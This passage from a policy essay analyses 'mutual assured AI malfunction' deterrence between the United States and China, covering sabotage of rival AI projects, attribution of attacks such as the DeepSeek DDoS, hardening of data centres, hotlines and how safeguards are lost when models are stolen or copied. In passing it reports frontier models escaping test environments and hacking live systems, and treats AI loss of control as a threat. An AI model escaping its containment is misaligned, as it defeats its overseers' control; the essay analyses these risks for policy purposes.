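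To keep the standoff from turning into a war, the paper also recommends that governments tell each other what would make them escalate. They should build large data centres far from cities, develop better cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which threats might not deter. They should also let rivals inspect their projects, perhaps with AI inspectors that report nothing except whether a site is breaking the rules, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

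Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first.

MAIM depends on states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, so it limits how secure those projects can be. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting model weights from well-financed terrorists but not from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Protection against those operations is roughly what RAND's highest security level, SL5, requires. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, also lists not pursuing SL5 among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. But a company that leaves itself open to sabotage is also open to theft and backdoors.

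### Would a rival's AI threaten survival?

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons to fear another country's superintelligence. A country that controlled one might invent weapons or defences that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. A country that lost control of one would endanger everybody, including its allies. Promises of good behaviour might ease the first fear a little, but not the second.

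In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), the analysts Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate. They put China about six months behind the United States at the time. A country that fell further behind could steal the leader's weights and could probably protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, and adds that discoveries still take years to test and manufacture.

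In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that a small gap today is little evidence of how large the gap would be after a recursion has begun. This answer is good if a recursion would be fast, but much weaker if chip shortages or slow experiments would hold it back.

Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on who is right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that leaders without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The same leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In early 2026 Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect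 a moment of profound disadvantage. Beijing could change its mind quickly, but if it does so only after recursive self-improvement has begun, it will have very little time to make a threat that anyone can respond to.

### Observing a rival's progress

A state that misjudges its rival's progress can attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one. Jason Ross Arnold gives examples of both in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The United States might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China has won.

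Arnold's main concern is that the things a foreign government can most easily count (chips, computing power and data centres) are an unreliable guide to progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data also matter, and they don't show up on satellite images. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which is a bad sign for a system of deterrence that depends on good intelligence.

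Rapid progress makes the problem worse, since a breakthrough might happen before spies could report it. Spies would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen US laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites. The most advanced systems may never leave the company that built them, and a country close to success would have good reason to appear further behind than it was.

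Even successful spying can be destabilising, because an agent who learns how close a company is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. The victim then can't tell whether the foreign government is monitoring progress or trying to build superintelligence first.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds that even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and that models keep gaining abilities after training as people connect them to new tools. A red line at fully automated research is therefore hard to define precisely, and a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

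Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without them it may not know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would closely resemble blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But this example shows only that a state can be vague about how much damage it will tolerate. A blackout would be obvious, whereas a recursion could begin inside a company without any outward sign.

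By October 2026 the small steps seemed to be under way. Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had become so important in AI engineering that the early stages of an intelligence explosion had arguably begun. If they are right, developers have been moving towards the red line for some time. No government appears to have said publicly how close developers may get to it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres, because foreign governments can observe these more easily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe uses of AI alone. An earlier line is easier to enforce, but it would forbid a lot of work that isn't a bid for dominance,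 so governments would have to give up more to accept it.

### Can a state afford to sabotage its rival?

Developers would struggle to protect themselves completely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction.

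The critics mostly accept that a state could do damage but doubt that it would last. Abecassis, for example, notes that developers can go back to saved copies. He has also taken part in role-playing exercises about a race to superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he has not seen an exercise in which it stopped AI development. He admits that the exercises are few, and they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

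Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it makes the rival spend money on protection, and a rival that fortifies its data centres instead of negotiating reveals its intentions. This is reasonable, but more modest than the original paper's claim that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume its competitors will disable the project before it nears completion. A delay could still decide a close race. If the leading country is six months ahead, a six-month setback removes its whole lead.

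The risk to the attacker is the more serious problem. Mazarr judges that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance, which may never come, rather than attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex aren't much of a counterexample, because Ukraine and Russia were already at war.

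Cheap, deniable sabotage may also become harder. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference, states could threaten them only with missiles, a situation they call dangerously unstable. An agreement not to fortify data centres is meant to prevent this, but the cybersecurity that keeps out foreign governments also keeps out criminals, so no company will want to go without it.

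### Making the threat believable and restraint worthwhile

Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it gives an attacker cover, but a developer that blames a failed run on bad luck or faulty chips learns nothing about what the attacker will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, which is true of a developer that already expects to be a target. They also say that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Such an attack has to be recognisable as an attack, and preferably as a response to something in particular, so it gives up much of the cover that made it low-risk.

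A rival may also think the threat is a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. Escalating gradually could prove that a government is serious, but it would require carrying out some of the attacks that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. In the United States, private companies also make many of the decisions about AI. A threat that frightens the government will slow these companies down only if the government is willing to restrain them.

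The rival must then believe that holding back will leave it better off. Three RAND analysts, including Mazarr, objected in 2025 that halting an AI programme would leave a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Delaney is more hopeful, reasoning that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack over it, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that mutual deterrence will slow both sides.

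Recent US measures give China little reason to expect much in return for restraint. US chip controls slow Chinese companies whether or not they are pursuing superintelligence, and so would the altered answers that US agencies recommend giving to suspected copiers. The US government has other reasons for these measures, but anyone who wants MAIM to work would have to offer China a better return for its restraint.

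### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to most of their points.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and vague lines can deter |
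| The victim can see missiles coming | A country could hide its projects, and outsiders struggle to judge what they can do | Inspections would help, and poor visibility is a danger in any AI race |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI makes it easier to disguise an attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Retaliation survives a first strike and gets through | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move elsewhere | MAIM relies on acting first, not on retaliation |
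| Weapons don't launch themselves | An AI system might escape human control | That gives even a country's allies a reason to object to a recursion |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments don't yet think in these terms | They will as they grasp the danger |

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply concerns retaliation. They accept that MAIM is pre-emption, meaning a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers several objections, because a state that acts first doesn't need to survive an attack or work out who was behind one.

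But Iran continued its nuclear programme despite the threats and Stuxnet. This suggests that threats may not stop a determined government, which may have to be attacked repeatedly. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues feared that each country would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM's rules would reduce it. Their claim is plausible if both governments adopt the rules, especially inspections, but Mazarr's fear seems better founded if they adopt only the threats.

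*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts another difference into mathematics. Suppose that a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π, that failure brings a disaster costing C, and that launching the strike costs I. The strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × C) ÷ π

If C is 1,000, I is negligible and the strike has a 90% chance of success, victory has to be worth more than 111. If the chance is only 10%, it has to be worth more than 9,000. A more terrible war raises this threshold and makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of the AI race, the severity of a disaster does not affect the decision, because a country cannot reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting, so fear of disaster is not enough to hold anyone back. This is a reason to take MAIM seriously, since the threat of sabotage would give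 each country something to lose by going ahead.

Some of MAIM's critics would prefer to make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also favours resilience. Supporters of MAIM would see such fortification as a sign that a country was preparing a bid for AI dominance. Who is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If it comes gradually, fortification mostly protects an industry, but if one country could leap ahead in a few months, fortification would remove its rivals' last means of stopping it short of war.

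### An invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding this kind of deterrence can be. Suppose that a developer gains G = 100 if its bid for dominance succeeds, loses D = 20 if a rival sabotages it, and gets R = 10 if it holds back. If p is the chance of successful sabotage, the bid is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × D = 100 − 120p

The developer should hold back only if 100 − 120p is less than 10, which means p must exceed 0.75. In general, p must exceed (G − R) ÷ (G + D).

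Sabotage succeeds only if the rival detects the bid, is willing to act, and carries out the sabotage effectively. If each has an independent 0.9 chance, p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The bid is then worth about 12.5, more than the 10 from restraint, so deterrence fails even though the rival is very likely to meet each condition. If each chance is 0.95, p is 0.857 and the bid is worth about −2.9, so deterrence holds.

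Changing one payoff at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Success is worth 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.97 |
| Sabotage costs the developer 80 instead of 20 | 0.50 |
| Restraint is worth 40 instead of 10 | 0.50 |
| Restraint costs the developer 20, as much as sabotage | 1.00 |

The second row is a serious problem for MAIM, because its supporters believe that the prize is enormous. With a prize of 1,000, each of the three chances would have to be about 0.99. The last row illustrates the RAND analysts' objection that even certain sabotage gives the developer no reason to stop if stopping is as bad as being sabotaged. Rewards look more efficient than threats in this example, since raising the value of restraint by 30 does as much as raising the harm from sabotage by 60.

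The model treats sabotage as total, although Abecassis expects it only to cause delay. If a sabotaged developer could recover and still end up with more than 10, no amount of sabotage would deter it. The three chances are also unlikely to be independent, because a government with good intelligence will be both more willing to act and more likely to succeed. If they were perfectly correlated, p would be 0.9 instead of 0.729 and deterrence would hold. A second rival would also strengthen deterrence, because two rivals with independent 0.729 chances would have a 0.93 chance that at least one succeeded.

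The developer's decision depends more on its estimate of the chances than on the actual chances, and a cautious leadership might hold back even when the average outcome favours a bid. The example also leaves out the consequences of sabotage for the saboteur. If the developer's government promised massive retaliation, the rival could become less willing to act, which would lower p without any improvement in computer security. The model also omits the possibility that a successful bid ends in loss of control, which would make it worth much less than 100 to anyone who took the danger seriously. In a more elaborate model from RAND, each side weighs the perceived benefits of arriving first against the perceived risks of going faster.

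Delaney estimates the probabilities in a similar chain of reasoning. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then take action that delays US development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Each later estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but he has gone through the arguments on both sides. By his estimates, MAIM is a real possibility but not the most likely outcome.

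### Does MAIM already describe the world?

The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". Its executive summary says only that the world is approaching such a situation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that "we may soon enter" one and that they expect it to become the default. The abstract's claim is the strongest and the one to test, because it implies that deterrence already works.

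Part of the case for deterrence by sabotage fits the record to December 2026. AI projects are vulnerable. Drones have put data centres out of action in several countries, and no developer is publicly known to have reached the security level needed to withstand a top-priority state operation. The United States and China also have strong reasons to spy on each other's AI, and surely do.

There is very little evidence that fear of sabotage restrains either the United States or China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead, which suggests he is not worried that rivals will punish a bid for first place. In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only constraints on the race were financial and physical, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.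 Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* still described the two countries as racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first, but this may reflect a lack of interest rather than deterrence.

Interest in slowing down grew in September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Fear of catastrophe also put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). This supports the claim that governments can come to see advanced AI as a danger to everyone, but a country that slows down because it fears its own AI isn't being deterred by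 its rival.

Supporters of MAIM could answer that nobody has yet made an open bid for dominance, so there has been nothing to sabotage, and that successful covert sabotage would stay secret. Both points are fair, but they make the claim that MAIM already exists almost impossible to test, because a world with MAIM would look the same as one in which governments had never considered it. Abecassis asked in 2025 why states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, beyond export controls, and there is still no good public answer.

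The clearest sign of MAIM would be a government naming an activity it was prepared to sabotage, or a developer abandoning a project because it expected an attack. Neither appears to have happened. *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026), a hostile commentary published by Aliran in Malaysia, reports that on 3 September 2026 Jacob Stokes, an analyst at CNAS, called for the US government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and physical measures. Stokes, who was promoting the think tank's report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), also said that US agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify acting. This was one analyst's recommendation, though the headline makes it sound like US policy. If the agencies had not yet begun that work, the United States was some way from being able to make the threat MAIM requires.

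## How attacks could escalate, and what might restrain them

Supporters of MAIM picture governments escalating sabotage deliberately, and slowly enough for a rival to back down. Governments could also escalate by accident. Nobody has publicly shown that a covert attack on an AI system led to a wider conflict, so the case for worrying about escalation rests mainly on argument, with some evidence from the drone strikes of 2026.

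### Routes to a wider conflict

A government could mistake a failed training run for sabotage. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that any given failure is an attack, and investigators then find an odd log entry that is five times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. If the officials had started at 30%, for example because of a crisis over Taiwan, the same entry would raise their estimate to 68%. Public threats of sabotage increase the risk of this mistake because they make every later accident look more suspicious.

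Espionage could also look like preparation for an attack. Governments tolerate a great deal of spying. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, and that people he met there in July discussed such figures without much alarm. But this tolerance depends on believing that the intruder only wants information. In February 2024 US agencies concluded that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for spying. An intruder's choice of targets would be a much weaker clue at an AI company, where almost everything is worth stealing.

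A government could blame the wrong state for an attack, or blame a state for one that no state carried out. Frontier models have escaped their test environments and hacked live systems on the internet (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). If such a model broke into a Chinese laboratory's systems, investigators would find an intrusion from an American company's servers and could reasonably suspect the US government.

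A government may strike early for fear of losing the chance, even without any misunderstanding. If it can disable a data centre today but won't be able to once the owner moves it underground, it has a reason to act now. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps what a country needs for AI, including chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and argues that in an arms race each side may try to degrade the other's supply as well as increase its own. The paper's model consists of hypotheses, so it can't show how strong this temptation is. The danger of an early strike is probably greatest while a country is building capacity to end a shortage, because its rival can see that it is losing an advantage.

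Finally, damage to shared civilian services can draw in countries outside the dispute. The Yandex outages reached Belarus and Armenia and stopped people abroad from ordering taxis, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Another government might get involved if a hospital system failed, though not over a taxi outage. The attacker may not know which foreign customers depend on the building it hits.

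### What investigators can establish

Intrusions, poisoned datasets and drone strikes leave very different evidence.

| Attack | Evidence | What investigators can often establish | What tends to stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Logs, malicious code, rented servers, payments | How the intruder got in, and which known group uses similar tools | Who gave the order, and what the intruder planned to do next |
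| Poisoned dataset | The text, its date, the website's registration | Who published the text, if anyone finds it | Whether the publisher meant it for a model, and whether it changed one |
| Drone strike | Wreckage, radar tracks, video | The type of drone and roughly where it came from | Why the attacker chose that building |

Investigators can trace intrusions best when hackers keep using the same equipment. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains behind a scanning system and a relay network that a group of Chinese contractors had built. Lee reports that the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. This is unusually good evidence of a link to a state, although a list of clients doesn't show which client ordered a particular intrusion. The seizure also came more than eight years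 after the group began operating in May 2018, which is longer than a government can wait when deciding how to respond to an attack.

AI agents may make attribution harder. In July, up to eight agents spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the operation, couldn't determine which model the hackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit. Lee complains that Chinese AI companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report criminal use of their products. Such reports could help when a model runs on the company's own servers, but if hackers run an open model on their own machines, its maker has nothing to report. Identifying the model would then reveal only which software the hackers chose.

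Poisoning through the public web leaves investigators much less evidence than a break-in would, and the text may have been online for a year before a model trained on it misbehaves. Finding the Pravda network's publisher didn't establish who was directing the network or whether it was writing for machines. An insider who corrupts a private dataset is easier to trace, provided the company records who changed which files.

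Drones are the easiest of the three to trace, because they leave wreckage and have a limited range. In 2026 Russia and Ukraine also claimed many of their own strikes. But such claims can be false. In September 2019 Yemen's Houthi movement claimed an attack on Saudi oil plants, but UN experts later concluded that the Houthis hadn't launched it, because the weapons couldn't have flown that far from Houthi-held territory. The US and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied it.

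### The attacks on DeepSeek

In January 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous for its R1 model, attackers flooded the company's services with traffic in a distributed denial-of-service attack. DeepSeek temporarily restricted new registrations, mostly to people with Chinese phone numbers.

Chinese state media pointed to the United States as the source of the attacks on DeepSeek. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the attacks had peaked with a massive attempt from US addresses to guess passwords, according to *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (The Star, 2025). The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that a security expert told CCTV all the recorded addresses were American. The BBC couldn't verify the claim about US addresses, according to its story *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (Saudi Gazette,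 2025).

The detailed findings came from Chinese security companies and were less simple. One of them, XLab, told Global Times (*DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, 2025) that the flood of traffic came mostly from the US, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. The password guessing came entirely from US addresses, but half of those were exits from VPNs, services that make a user's traffic appear to come from somewhere else. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) traced 20% of the attacking infrastructure it monitored to the US, 17% to Britain, 9% to Australia and the rest, more than half, to other places, but the location of infrastructure does not establish who is using it.

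XLab noted that the attack traffic against DeepSeek on 28 January peaked between 14:00 and 15:00 on the US east coast, or about 20:00 in Berlin. Automated attacks can run at any hour, so this timing is weak evidence of where the attackers were. NSFOCUS inferred a professional team from the attackers' timing and from how quickly they followed DeepSeek to a new address. That inference is probably right, but it doesn't show that a state was responsible, because others can hire professionals too.

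On 30 January two botnets joined the attacks on DeepSeek. A botnet is a network of devices, such as home routers and cameras, that have been hijacked, usually without their owners' knowledge. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) reports that XLab compared the two to "professional hitmen" because they regularly took orders from customers. Both descended from code that leaked in 2016 and that criminals have widely reused, so similar code is poor evidence of who controlled them.

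One of the botnets, HailBot, printed the words "hail china mainland" when it ran. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) called this an obvious attempt to frame China. The message could equally be a joke. Early versions of the other botnet, RapperBot, contained a link to a rap video, which is weak evidence of who made the botnet.

In August 2025 prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, over the RapperBot botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. Part of the attack therefore led to an American, but prosecutors accused him of selling attacks, not of working for his government. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Foltz admitted wiping the botnet's logs about once a week, so investigators couldn't count its customers. The surviving records ran from April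 to early August and so didn't cover the January attacks.

An investigator in Beijing could have traced the IP addresses used in the attack on DeepSeek to the United States, and a botnet to Oregon, and still had no evidence of a US state operation. The botnet's customer could have been a competitor, an extortionist, a government or somebody showing off. But the timing would have added to the suspicion, because the White House said that same week that its National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek.

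### Did retaliation restrain Russia or Ukraine?

Retaliation did not stop either side from attacking data centres. Kyiv gave Russia's September strikes as its reason for hitting Yandex. Russia continued even after losing Yandex's services. On 7 December its Defence Ministry said it had struck a data centre in Kharkiv belonging to the telecoms company Ukrtelecom, according to *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Russia may have struck less often than it would have without the Ukrainian response, but one later strike isn't enough to tell.

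Russia mostly responded to its losses by preparing for more of them. According to Hyatt's *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity* (2026), President Vladimir Putin ordered data centres to reserve capacity that the state can claim within 24 hours. Companies began looking for capacity abroad because customers already occupied nearly 90% of the cloud resources available in Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Reserving capacity for the state therefore probably leaves less for businesses. *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) notes that the AI industry was short of chips and electricity before the strikes.

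The physical lessons of Ukraine's attack on Yandex apply to the US and China better than the political ones do. In any country, data centres can burn, repairs take a long time, and foreign customers lose services. But Ukraine was already at war, so it didn't have to decide whether the attack was worth starting one, as Washington or Beijing would. Each of them also has much more left to lose, including trade with the other. That should make a first strike less likely, but more alarming if it happened, because the two countries would have been at peace.

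Ukraine bombed Yandex's AI computers without provoking a Russian nuclear response, but this offers only limited reassurance about future attacks on nuclear powers. Yandex trailed the frontier by a long way, and Moscow had no reason to think the strikes would decide who dominated the world. Washington would see a Chinese strike on the leading American laboratory during a race to superintelligence very differently.

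### Iran's threats and the UAE's campus

Iran has openly threatened AI facilities. In April 2026 its armed forces published a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." In October the head of its Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). By 23 October the threat covered seven Gulf countries and their oil infrastructure, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

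This is deterrence by punishment, but it isn't MAIM, because Iran made its threat conditional on a new attack by the United States and Israel and didn't demand that anyone stop developing AI. The data centres were valuable targets within reach, like the oil facilities. Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, similarly described the threat as a warning about the billions of dollars invested there. Most of the harm would fall on Gulf countries, which can't decide by themselves whether the United States attacks.

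The threats were credible because Iranian drones had already hit Amazon's data centres in March. A month before the October threats, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cited six people who knew about the plans for the UAE's five-gigawatt AI campus. Four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Sources also described air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

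The first phase, a $30 billion cluster near an air base that hosts US troops, should go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how close they were to approval. In June, Combs (2026) had reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* on assurances at a forum that major companies wouldn't leave the Gulf. Both reports could be right, because Iran's attacks seem to have changed where and how the UAE builds without stopping construction.

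### Hardening and dispersal

Burying and spreading out data centres is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has ten drones, each with a 50% chance of disabling its target. Against a single site, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If the owner splits the same computers among ten sites and the attacker sends one drone to each, the attacker can expect to disable five and has a 0.1% chance of disabling all ten. The example exaggerates the benefit of spreading out, because a real ten-square-mile campus wouldn't shut down after one hit.

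Dispersal already works for ordinary services, as Datagroup in Kyiv and most of Amazon's affected customers in the Gulf showed. It is harder for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows them down. Data centres are also hard to defend. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that they can't be moved to safety, unlike the B-1 bombers that the US moved out of Britain in October.

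Keeping backups abroad can reduce the risk from attacks, but it can also spread the risk to other countries. Russian companies have looked for sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. Ukraine would presumably hesitate to bomb Kazakhstan, which partly protects backups there, but an attack would involve another country.

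MAIM's supporters object that fortifying data centers looks suspicious, so a rival might strike before construction is finished. That could happen in a race to superintelligence, but the UAE has a much simpler reason for wanting bunkers. Governments could reduce suspicion by protecting backups, power and cooling before they bury their largest training clusters.

### Critical infrastructure status

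Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US non-profit, proposed in August 2026 that the US government declare the AI sector critical infrastructure and put the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of protecting it. Its definition of the sector covers model weights, data centres, chips and the systems that developers use for evaluation and alignment. Sixteen sectors already have this status. It brings them help after attacks, security software and threat intelligence, often for free.

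Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to gain this protection eventually, either in a new sector or an existing one. But he predicted a turf war between government departments and noted that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status. If every important industry is labeled critical, officials can't use the label to decide whom to help first.

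Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure might also discourage foreign attacks a little. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, and a formal designation would make it harder to claim that an AI company was an ordinary business. But the label's deterrent effect is limited. In June 2021 President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. Eight months later, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the US company Viasat, an attack the US and its allies blamed on Russia.

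### Hotlines, target limits and verification

A crisis hotline would be most useful when a government needs to explain its own side's behaviour. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could call Beijing, say so, and offer the network addresses involved. A hotline is much less useful for asking whether the other side sabotaged a training run, because an innocent government and a guilty one would both say no. It also only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

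Agreed limits on targets need more than an announcement to hold. On 11 October 2026, President Trump said that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to stop attacking each other's energy facilities. Moscow didn't immediately comment, according to PBS News' *Trump claims Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire' despite continued attacks* (2026), and Ukrainian officials reported more Russian strikes on energy facilities the next day. Kullab (2026) notes in *Kyiv says Russian strikes on energy facilities continue despite Trump's 'energy ceasefire'* that Trump had announced a similar agreement in September, also without details, and that nothing came of it.

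India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, despite several armed conflicts. The US and China could make a similar agreement about data centres, but each would worry that it was handing over a list of targets. This worry is weaker for large sites that satellites can already see, and stronger for secret ones, which a government would probably leave off the list. The two sides would also have to decide whether a site loses its protection if it has a single military customer.

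A ban on physical strikes would be fairly easy to verify, because the damage is visible and investigators can usually work out where the attack came from. A ban on covert tampering would be much harder to verify, because the victim would have to notice the tampering and then prove who did it, perhaps by showing foreign inspectors the logs and training code it most wants to keep secret. Inspectors who saw enough to settle the question might also learn enough to copy the model or sabotage it later.

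## Safeguards on stolen and copied models

A country that copies a rival's model gets only some of its safeguards, and which ones it gets depends on whether it stole the weights or trained its own model on the rival model's answers.

| Safeguard | If a state steals the weights | If a company copies the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | They stay on the developer's servers | They block some answers, so the student never learns from them |
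| Monitoring and account bans | They no longer apply | They slow the copying but have no hold on the finished student |
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights, but further training can weaken them | They pass on only if the copier collects refusals and keeps them |
| Dangerous material left out of training | It stays missing until the thief supplies it | It is missing from the answers too, but the student may learn it elsewhere |

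### After a theft

Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, makes this point about open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it applies equally to stolen models.

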